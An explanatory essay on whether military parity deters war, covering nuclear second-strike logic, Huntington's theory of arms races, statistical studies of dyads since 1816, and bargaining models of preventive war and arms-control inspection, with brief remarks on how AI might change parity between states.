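# When equal military capability fails to deter: past arms races and AI

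## What is parity supposed to prevent?

Military parity is rough equality between rivals in some capability. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Parity is supposed to deter because, if two states hold the same weapon, each knows what it would suffer in return for using it and so holds back. Strategists have reasoned this way about battle fleets, poison gas and above all nuclear weapons, and the same reasoning now appears in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI).

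"Holding back" can mean three things, however. A state may refrain from attacking its rival at all. It may fight the rival but leave a particular weapon unused, which is restraint in use. Or it may limit how much of the weapon it develops and deploys, by treaty or tacit agreement, which is restraint in building. Each of these has occurred without the others. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, yet both kept building atom bombs, then hydrogen bombs and ballistic missiles. Britain and Germany fought for more than five years from 1939, and neither used its gas on the battlefield. The political scientist Samuel Huntington notes in *Arms Races* (1958) that the same two governments had fixed the relative size of their navies in 1935. That agreement lasted until April 1939, five months before they went to war.

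The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists similar goals for arms control: making war less likely, making it less destructive, and spending less on preparing for it. A measure that serves one of these goals can work against another, depending on what exactly is equal between the two forces.

### Equal numbers and equal outcomes

Analysts can measure parity by counting weapons or by assessing what each side could do to the other with the weapons it has.

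Which side was ahead in the US-Soviet arms race depended on what was counted. Richard Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, found in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974) that the Soviet Union passed the United States in total nuclear delivery systems in 1970 while still trailing in quality and in the number of re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads to their targets. But even an undisputed count would not show how much of a force would still work after an attack on it, which matters most for deterrence.

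Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, made this point against almost everyone then writing on nuclear strategy. To deter an attack, he wrote, "means being able to strike back in spite of it." The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never arrive. Even if they were spread over ten bases and protected by very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the huge attack aimed at it. It also followed that matching the enemy's weapons was the wrong goal, since a single old bomb could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

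Weapons that could do this make up a second-strike force. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force. It has to operate steadily in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the enemy's attack, and receive a decision to retaliate. It then has to reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can choose which hurdle to raise, and when. Wohlstetter's forecasts held up less well than his logic. He feared that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but the "missile gap" of the early 1960s turned out to favour the Americans.

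The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared the problem to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but one of them might survive, so shooting first was a great advantage. Two equally matched gunfighters are therefore in more danger than two men who each know they will live long enough to shoot back. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, from the same period, warned that a vulnerable bomber force would probably make the Americans "rather trigger happy", and the Russians equally so, because striking first would be each side's only defence.

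Two forces of very different sizes can be equal in what would survive an enemy's first strike. Schelling noted that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 per cent chance of survival, since on average 200 of the 2,000 would survive.

Schelling also worked through a case with missiles. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate adequately, and each incoming missile carries one warhead and has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, because cutting the survivors to a quarter takes two shots at every target. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. So although the two sides are equal in both cases, when each has 200 missiles, either can reduce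 the other to the minimum it needs to retaliate, and when each has 800, neither can come close. Schelling called the model greatly simplified and did not offer it as a general argument for more weapons. It shows that a treaty holding both sides to a low, equal number could succeed in limiting how many missiles they build and still make an attack more tempting.

All this assumes weapons whose main purpose is to hurt, and not all weapons are like that. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observed that opposing strengths may cancel out but that pain and grief do not. Two equal battle fleets may block each other, though an admiral may still hope to win with better gunnery or luck. When two nuclear forces can both survive an attack, neither blocks the other, so each side can still ruin its rival and neither can hope to win. Schelling concluded that Americans should perhaps not even want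 to be the only ones with undetectable missile submarines, because a rival that fears for its own force has a reason to strike early.

### Why equals keep building

If safe retaliation is enough, two rivals could in principle stop building weapons once both are capable of it. One obstacle is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies, whether or not Britain intended to. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thought they were half right. They often overlooked that German trade and colonies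 were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

Poor information makes the dilemma worse. In 1914, according to Huntington, the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, and the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs, though the two agreed about the armies of third countries. If each side wants only parity but judges it by figures like these, both will keep recruiting, and each will take the other's recruits as proof that it was right to do so. A state that only wants to be safe may also aim for a margin above parity in case its estimates are too low, and its rival cannot tell that margin from preparation for war.

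### How a new weapon resets the count

Even a settled military balance lasts only as long as the weapons it is based on matter. According to Huntington, France kept its navy at about two thirds of British strength for nearly a century before 1841. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the heaviest warships of the time, and France had 45. France then moved quickly to steam, and by 1858 each country had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain's lead in sailing ships had grown proportionally, to 35 against 10, but sailing ships no longer decided who controlled the sea. Armoured ships upset the balance again. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had 7.

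A large stock of weapons takes decades to build. When a new type makes it obsolete, the side with more of the old type loses more, and both start near zero in the new one. The leader also has a reason to delay adopting the new type. The British Admiralty kept laying down wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it asked for the largest purchase of timber in its history. But the French advantage in ironclads was brief. Britain had more industry, and by 1866 it led by nineteen ironclads to thirteen, roughly the old ratio. The all-big-gun battleship *Dreadnought* similarly reset the Anglo-German count after 1905.

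Huntington built a general theory on episodes like these. He defined an arms race as a progressive and competitive peacetime build-up of armaments by two states or coalitions that have conflicting aims or fear each other. He separated races in quantity, in which each side adds more of the same forces, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better kinds. In a race in quantity, the side with more resources and determination takes the lead and usually keeps it, so the side about to fall behind may prefer to fight before that happens. A race in quality is like a series of "hundred yard dashes", each from a new starting line, so rapid innovation keeps bringing the rivals back towards parity.

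Huntington gave two reasons why neither side would keep a technical lead for long. First, separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen weapon ten months after. Second, modern weapons take years to get from design to mass production, and in that time the secret leaks and the rival starts its own programme. Huntington also argued that the two kinds of race affect domestic politics differently. A race in quantity takes a growing share of a country's money and young men, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. In a race for quality, the new weapons largely replace the old, so spending need not keep rising. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced the *Dreadnought*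 in those years.

From this he concluded that a race in quantity is more likely to end in war than a race in quality, and that a race in quality might be "a most desirable form of competition" for the United States and the Soviet Union. He also thought that any race is most dangerous in its early phases, especially when one side is about to overtake the other.

The historical evidence that races in quantity are more likely to end in war than races in quality is suggestive but rather thin. Huntington listed thirteen races, twelve of which were over when he wrote. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified four of the six races in quantity alone as ending in war, against one of the six in which quality played a part. This fits Huntington's prediction, but hardly any of the twelve was a race in quality alone, and the Anglo-German naval race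 is listed as petering out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war. Jennings tested the theory on the superpowers. He counted a race in quantity only if increases averaged at least 5 per cent a year for three years and the other side responded in kind. He found an intense one from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968, followed by a shift towards quality, and gave Huntington "qualified support". But the superpowers did not go to war in any of these periods, so the case cannot show which kind of race is more likely to end in war.

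Huntington's essay is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's, which appeared in the same year. Huntington expected science to produce parity in the sense that both sides would soon have the newest weapon. But if that weapon is a missile accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their shelters, both rivals may acquire it within months of each other and remain equal on every count, yet each would then have a reason to shoot first. Jennings noted that the French thinker Raymond Aron saw the qualitative side of the competition as the main threat to peace between the superpowers.

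### Is there such a thing as an arms race?

Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, doubted whether "arms race" was a sound category. States that think they may have to fight each other will naturally arm, and wars seldom break out between states that had never considered each other enemies. Some wars will therefore follow build-ups, whether or not the build-ups helped to cause them. Scholars had no agreed way of telling a "race" from ordinary preparation for defence, and Gray suspected that the term was "mainly metaphor". The problem remains in later statistical work. Susan Sample, in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, found that arming is associated with the escalation of disputes to war, but Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

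Gray also rejected the idea that the superpowers matched each other move for move. He argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans, bureaucratic habit and the country's own military doctrine. Moscow responded to the overall level of American spending and adapted its forces to specific threats from American weapons, but there was little tit for tat between major programmes. Gray's certainty about Soviet motives goes well beyond the evidence he offers, and he undercuts his own scepticism by declaring that an arms race plainly existed, with the Soviet Union running and the United States jogging. His objection about cause still stands. If two rivals arrive at equal forces for separate domestic reasons, neither can assume that the other will return its restraint.

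Three features of AI may change how parity works. First, AI systems can help build better AI systems, so a lead might compound, whereas Huntington expected each round of an arms race to begin afresh. Second, software capability is much harder to observe than ships in a dockyard, so rivals may not know whether they are at parity. Third, civilian firms and armed forces use much the same chips and models. This raises a sharper version of an objection that German delegates made at the Hague in 1899, that a freeze on military budgets would leave Russia free to build railways towards their border.

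## Do equally matched states fight less?

Two long-standing theories of international politics make opposite predictions about whether equally matched states fight less. Balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, the absence of a world government to enforce rules between states. A state that becomes much stronger than the others can impose its will on them because nobody can stop it. The theory therefore predicts that war is most likely when power is lopsided and that rivals of roughly equal strength deter each other.

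Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, treats international politics as a hierarchy in which one dominant state has shaped the rules and is usually too strong for others to contest them. If a country that dislikes those rules industrialises and grows, it has a fair chance of changing them by force once it has caught up, so the danger is greatest at that point. Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, found that the strongest powers fought each other only when they were about equal and one was overtaking the other. Even then, war followed in only five cases out of ten. The pattern seems to predate industrialisation, since great-power war between 1648 and 1815 was also most likely when a challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant power.

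Balance-of-power theorists think the strong state needs deterring because it can expect to win a war, while power transition theorists worry about the rising state, which until recently could not expect to win one. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, balance-of-power theory implies that governments should seek parity, while power transition theory implies that the leading state should keep its lead and offer a rising power concessions in proportion to its growth.

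Moul (2009), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, examined a third argument, which starts from the balance of power but concludes that parity encourages war. Both governments know who would win if one state is ten times as strong as the other, but because nobody can measure power precisely, two states of similar strength may each sincerely expect to win. The French and German staffs of 1914 similarly misjudged the size of each other's army. Moul tested whether European great powers within reach of one another fought as they approached parity, and found some evidence that they did.

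### Pairs of states since 1816

In most statistical studies, researchers take a pair of states, called a dyad, and check whether the two had a militarised dispute or a war in a given year. To measure how equal the states were, they usually use the capability index from the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on states and wars since 1816. A state's score is its average share of the world total across six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state with 10 per cent of the world total in each component would score 0.10, and if its neighbour scored 0.05, the ratio between them would be two to one.

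Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, applied this approach to all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. On its own, approximate equality was associated with a higher risk of war. When he considered several conditions together, the absence of overwhelming preponderance still made war more likely, but it ranked fifth of the six conditions that mattered, while being neighbours ranked first. "Absence of overwhelming preponderance" is a looser condition than parity, since it includes pairs in which one state is twice as strong as the other.

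Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so a sample of all pairs is a poor test of whether parity prevents war. *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* looks only at long-standing rivals, in 456 disputes between 1816 and 1986. Parity, and shifts towards it, were roughly twice as likely to be associated with war as preponderance was. This is probably the most direct evidence against the idea that equality keeps rivals at peace.

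However, peace between unequal states may only mean that the weaker one gave in. In March 1939, Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands without a war. A study that counts wars would record this as a success for preponderance, although nothing had deterred Germany. The finding that unequal pairs fight fewer wars therefore supports preponderance less than it seems to.

The size of the states also complicates the comparison. Large, powerful countries have more means and more reasons to get into conflicts, and *Gravitating toward War* reports that most studies don't properly account for this. In its results, unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict, but power itself raises the risk. A state that arms until it outclasses its neighbour makes the pair less equal, which seems to lower the risk of conflict, but it also becomes more powerful, which raises the risk.

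Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that parity affects conflict. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, and neighbours then develop under similar conditions, so they often have similar capabilities. They are also the states most likely to have unsettled borders with each other. Differences in capability change little over time, so parity may be linked to disputes only because equally matched states are often neighbours with unsettled borders. Controlling for any of several measures of the conditions under which states entered the system removed the statistical link between parity and the onset of disputes from 1816 to 2001. Gibler also found no link between parity and war in that period.

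This is a serious problem for power transition theory, at least as a general account of war. It is less damaging to the theory's account of the great powers, which the theory was built to explain and whose growth rates have sometimes differed a great deal. It does not support balance-of-power theory either, because a finding of no relationship means that equality did not prevent wars.

The results also depend on how a researcher sets up the data. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzes the same records, from 1816 to 2014, in two ways. The first analysis shows that the stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts. The second covers whether a pair has a confrontation at all, and unequal pairs have fewer, as power transition theory predicts. These results are compatible, although the chapter treats them as contradictory and leaves the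 puzzle open. Confrontations may be rarer between unequal states, with the stronger side starting most of those that occur. Balance-of-power theory would then be right that the stronger state is more likely to be the aggressor, but wrong that equality keeps the peace.

Either way the effect is small. In the first set-up, the estimates imply that a tenfold advantage in capability raises the odds that a state will start a confrontation by about 21 per cent, whereas being neighbours multiplies those odds by about 23. In both set-ups, the predicted probability of a confrontation barely changes across the whole range of power ratios, so a government could infer very little about its chances of war from relative capability alone.

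### Do arms races turn disputes into wars?

Other studies look at arming rather than equality. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) tested whether a serious dispute between major powers was more likely to become a war if the two had been in an arms race. He fitted curves to each power's military spending, calculated how fast it was rising before the dispute, and combined the two rates into an index. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

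Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not replicate this result with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only when both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Susan Sample later ran a series of tests that combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Her figures in the table come from one of these tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

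| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's result depends heavily on the two world wars. He split each into separate pairs of opponents, so a war of three great powers against two others would count as six wars, even though the same few decisions produced all six. He even included the 1945 war between the Soviet Union and Japan, which began in the last weeks of the Second World War, after both had been fighting in it for years. His index could also count a build-up by one side alone as an arms race. He never published the measurements behind the index, so critics could not check them.

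Diehl's figures still point the same way as Wallace's, but with only 13 arms races, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In Sample's larger dataset, about 6 of the disputes that followed an arms race should have ended in war if arms races made no difference, but 14 did. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, which use a provisional measure of mutual build-ups, show similar rates: 21 per cent ended in war after a build-up and 8 per cent without one.

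A roughly threefold difference is large, but much smaller than the twentyfold difference Wallace reported. In Sample's table, nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars began without an arms race, so these figures can't be used to predict a particular war.

All of these counts are flawed because they begin with disputes, and if arming deters, it should prevent many disputes from starting. Imagine 100 pairs of rivals that arm and 100 that do not. Arming makes the first group so cautious that only 5 pairs have a dispute, and 2 of those disputes end in war. In the second group, 40 pairs have a dispute, and 4 of those disputes end in war. A researcher who looked only at disputes would find that 40 per cent led to war with arming and 10 per cent without it, although the rivals that armed had half as many wars.

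Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to remove this flaw. They looked for arms races among states that regarded each other as rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. If deterrence had been the main effect, disputes at least should have become rarer. Of the studies of arms races described here, this one bears most directly on deterrence, and its findings count against the old maxim that a state which wants peace should prepare for war.

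Gray's objection about cause still applies to this result. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began building up against each other in 1996 and went to war over their border in 1998. The build-up may have made the war more likely, or both may have followed from the border quarrel. Controlling for known sources of hostility helps, but governments usually know more about their rivals' intentions than a data set records, and they arm when they are worried. Researchers would need to follow rivals over long periods and compare similarly bitter quarrels with and without arming to separate these possibilities. Crescenzi and Diehl called for more such long-run work in their reply to Sample.

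### Great powers and new weapons

The capability index compares whole countries, and the arms-race studies compare growth in military spending. Two states that each raise spending by 10 per cent a year are racing by Diehl's definition, even if one spends five times as much as the other. Neither approach tests whether two rivals that hold the same weapon restrain each other, which was the strategists' idea behind parity in poison gas or missiles.

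The index barely reflects new technology. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test in 1949 affected the six components only through what the programme had added to military spending, personnel and energy use. The index also does not measure how many weapons would survive an attack. It gives so much weight to population and heavy industry that China passed the United States on it in the 1990s, even though American forces were far more advanced.

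Researchers have proposed better measures. One takes a country's economic output and subtracts what its people need to survive, leaving the resources a government could spend on other things. Another uses machine learning on past conflicts to estimate which side would win. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that all these measures correlate strongly with the older index, so switching between them seldom changes a result much. This is reassuring for studies of industrial-era armies, but it does not help with a weapon whose effect depends little on the size of the economy behind it.

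The number of great-power cases is also small. Bremer could draw on every pair of states over 150 years, but power transition theory concerns the few countries at the top, and *The War Ledger* had only ten cases of overtaking. Reclassifying two of them could lower the rate of war from 50 per cent to 30 or raise it to 70. Adding small states produces more data, but a border war between two new countries may have little in common with a contest for world leadership, and even less with one in which both sides could destroy each other.

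The data also come mostly from before nuclear weapons. Bremer's data end in 1965 and Diehl's in 1970, and both cover more than 130 years before two rivals had the bomb. Sample later found that build-ups between major powers were associated with escalation before 1945 but not afterwards. The superpowers went through several serious crises in the decade after their intense race of 1949 to 1953, and none led to war between them. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation and a good one, but its effect is hard to isolate. After 1945 there were also fewer great powers, they were organised into stable alliances, and the two strongest were an ocean apart and had no territorial dispute with each other.

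## When does equality make restraint rational?

Statistics on past disputes do not explain why some equal rivals hold back and others do not. A simple model can at least set out the possible reasons, because the modeler has to specify what each side would gain by abandoning restraint.

Models of arms races often start from the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two equally strong states decide whether to build a new weapon. If both hold back, each receives a payoff R. If both build, they spend money without gaining an advantage, so each receives a lower payoff, P. A state that builds alone receives the highest payoff, T, and its rival receives the lowest. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and the lowest payoff is 0. If the states play only once, each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both receive 1 when they could have had 3.

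Repetition allows each state to punish the other. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that its rival has cheated, and then builds in every later period. The force of this threat depends on d, the weight a state gives to next period's payoff compared with this period's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff a period later is worth 0.81. A state that cheats unnoticed for k periods receives T in each of them and P ever after. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

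d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

On the right, T − R is what a cheater gains in each period before its rival notices, and T − P is how far its payoff drops afterwards. With these payoffs the ratio is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint remains rational with a delay of six periods but not seven. The delay includes the time the rival needs to respond, so slow production weakens the case for restraint as much as equally slow detection.

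Experiments suggest that people cooperate readily when they can respond to each other quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had anonymous pairs play versions of the prisoner's dilemma in 60-second rounds, during which each player could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. A government would respond much more slowly if it had to find a hidden factory first, which would make cooperation harder to sustain.

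Equality helps in this game because both sides have the same amount to lose from a race. If one state instead expects to win, with a P of 2.5, its ratio rises to 0.8 and it will hold back only if its rival would respond within two periods.

The same payoffs can describe restraint in using a weapon, with T as the payoff from being the only side to use it. The victim of such an attack usually notices at once, so k is 1, and restraint holds if d is at least 0.5. Rivals may therefore refrain from using a weapon even though they cannot stop each other from building it.

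The two sides also have to agree on what restraint means. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are always many ways to write an arms treaty and each side will prefer different ones. In his model, states first bargain over the terms and then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When d is high, each side cares more about the future, which makes a deal easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Equality does not settle the disagreement over terms if each side is ahead on a different measure, as the superpowers were in 1970.

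### When striking first pays

The repeated game assumes that a state can still retaliate after its rival has cheated. Fearon's earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), uses the example of two gunslingers, as Schelling did. Both would prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither could trust the other's promise not to shoot him in the back. Repeating the game does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. A lead in weapons that the rival could never make up would remove the threat of retaliation in much the same way.

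To apply this to states, let everything in dispute be worth 1, and suppose war does 0.05 of damage to each side. Suppose also that either state would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if the other did. Striking first is then worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so each state needs at least 55 per cent of the stakes to leave the other alone, and no division can give both that much. This holds even though the two are equal and both would prefer an even split to a war. In general, no peaceful division is safe if the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.2, is larger than the combined damage from war, here 0.1.

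Fearon doubted that wars start quite this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. They had all lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal and so makes other quarrels more dangerous. With no such advantage, each state in the example needs 45 per cent of the stakes, which leaves 10 per cent to bargain over. If the side that strikes first has a 0.52 chance of winning and the side that strikes second has 0.48, only 6 per cent is left.

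Fear can also lead to an attack that neither side wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could reason their way into such an attack. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a surprise attack a value of h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and a simultaneous attack a value of 0. If h is 0.5, neither side has reason to attack a rival that is certain to wait. But suppose the rival might attack anyway, perhaps irrationally or by mistake, with probability q. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) − qh and attacking is worth (1 − q)h, so waiting is better as long as q is below 1 − h, or 0.5 in this example. When q is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and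 attacking 0.4, but when q rises to 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1.

Schelling found that mutual fear does not turn a small q into a serious danger if both sides calculate and both know the original risks. Either those risks are large enough by themselves to justify an attack, or they are not, and then neither side has anything further to fear. He got a spiral, in which each side's fear increases the other's, only by assuming that people shoot out of nervousness and become more likely to fire as they become more frightened.

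His analysis also implies that a state can gain by visibly weakening its ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying to improve the rival's warning system. If surprise attacks by either side worked only half the time, the expected value of attempting one would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and both sides could tolerate a q of almost 0.75.

### When power is about to shift

Two states may be equal today and know that this will not last. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will fall to 0.3 next period and stay there. War still does each side damage equal to 0.05 of the stakes, so fighting now is worth 0.45 to the declining state. After the shift, the rival could get 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 by fighting and would not settle for less, so the declining state could expect at most 0.35. If it gives enough weight to the future, it does better to attack while the two are still equal.

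The rising state would willingly promise better terms to avoid this, but it faces a commitment problem, because nobody could hold it to those terms once it was stronger. It could offer more now, while its weakness still gives it a reason to. But if d is 0.9, receiving everything for one period and 0.35 in every later period is worth an average of only 0.415 per period, which is less than 0.45. If d were 0.8, the same offer would be worth 0.48 and could keep the peace. Patience therefore makes preventive attack more tempting, although it supports restraint in the repeated game.

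In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed more generally that peaceful bargaining breaks down if power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.2 and the saving is 0.1. If the same decline were spread over four periods, at 0.05 each, it would no longer rule out peace. Powell also showed that first-strike advantages can work through the same mechanism, since a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival.

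This may help explain why only half of Organski and Kugler's cases of overtaking led to war. In the others, power may have shifted too slowly, or the likely losses from war may have looked too great.

In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise moderation, but Fearon thought such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thought this worry made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to the period before one state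 develops superintelligent AI.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes they did. This solution requires a source of power that one state can transfer to another.

Equality can also cost too much to maintain. Suppose two states split the stakes evenly, but each must spend 0.1 in every period to deter the other. Each is left with 0.4, which is less than the 0.45 it could expect from a war that ended the rivalry. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive it to war or dictatorship. He asked whether the country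 might then have a duty to start a war at the best moment it could choose, though it never started one.

### When inspection gives too much away

Arms races waste money that both sides could keep, so rivals should often want to limit them. A state that fears cheating could ask to inspect its rival, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that even a rival that intends to comply may refuse, because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

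In their model, one state can arm and another monitors it. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal that depends on inspection.

The repeated game gives a rough estimate of the first requirement. With the payoffs used above, if inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheater in every period, that chance must be at least one in nine. The war example limits how much inspection can help the inspecting state win a war. If two equal states split the stakes evenly, inspection must not raise the inspecting state's chance of winning above 0.55, because it would then expect to gain more from war than from keeping its half.

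Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection did not affect the military balance, states would always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors. Only one state can arm in the main version of their model, but they report in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on what it limits and how strictly. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few hidden bombs would matter much more against a state with none than against a state with a hundred. Small weapons that a state can build quickly at many sites need more intrusive inspection, and so do weapons that resemble civilian goods.

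Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three cases:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either could have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide.
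- **The great powers between the world wars.** Governments could count large warships without inspectors, and they agreed to limit them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. France insisted on these, but Britain feared that they would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **The Cold War.** Satellites made the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible after similar talks in 1964 had failed. Satellites could not keep track of mobile intermediate-range missiles, so a ban on those required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, and a sensor at a missile factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others.

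The Cold War case is the most convincing, because the same two rivals failed to agree on one set of inspections and later accepted another. But Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they decided their military's objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with security. That suggests domestic politics mattered more than the model allows.

The Iraqi case supports the claim that Saddam had reasons other than hidden weapons for keeping inspectors out. It is weaker evidence that war would have been avoided if inspection had posed no danger to him, because the United States was already trying to remove him and might have kept trying even with proof that he had disarmed.

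### Four tests for restraint

The model gives four tests for any pair of rivals. The first two mainly concern whether a state will attack, and the other two whether it will limit what it builds. The table lists the thresholds from the worked examples. These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen and are not estimates for any real weapon.

| Test | Condition that favours restraint | Threshold in the examples |
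|---|---|---|
| Does striking first pay? | Striking first improves the chance of winning by less than the combined cost of war | A gap below 0.10 |
| Is power about to shift? | The shift in one period is smaller than the combined cost of war | A shift below 0.10 |
| Can cheating be seen in time? | The rival notices and responds before cheating has paid off | Six periods at most |
| Can inspection be tolerated? | Inspection that is good enough to deter cheating does not make attack worthwhile | A rise of at most 0.05 in the inspector's chance of winning |

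States that can detect cheating by their own means do not need to pass the fourth test. None of the four tests requires the rivals to be equal. Equality makes a race less attractive to the side that would otherwise expect to win, but two perfectly equal states can still fail all four tests.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but domestic politics can give a government different interests from its country's. Powell describes a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose the ruling faction gets 80 per cent of whatever the country has while in office and 20 per cent when out. In peace, the country holds half of the disputed stakes and the faction has an even chance of staying in office, so the faction expects 0.25. War would give the country an even chance of winning all the stakes, less a tenth lost in the fighting, and victory would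 keep the faction in office. The faction therefore expects 0.36 from war, more than it expects from peace, even though the country expects only 0.45 from war, compared with 0.5 in peace.

Calculations about whether to attack also assume that both sides know the odds. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made winning harder. Leaders may also misread the evidence they have. If a rival refuses to back down, a rational government should consider that it may have underestimated the rival's strength. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis.

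Even with accurate numbers, the tests could not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

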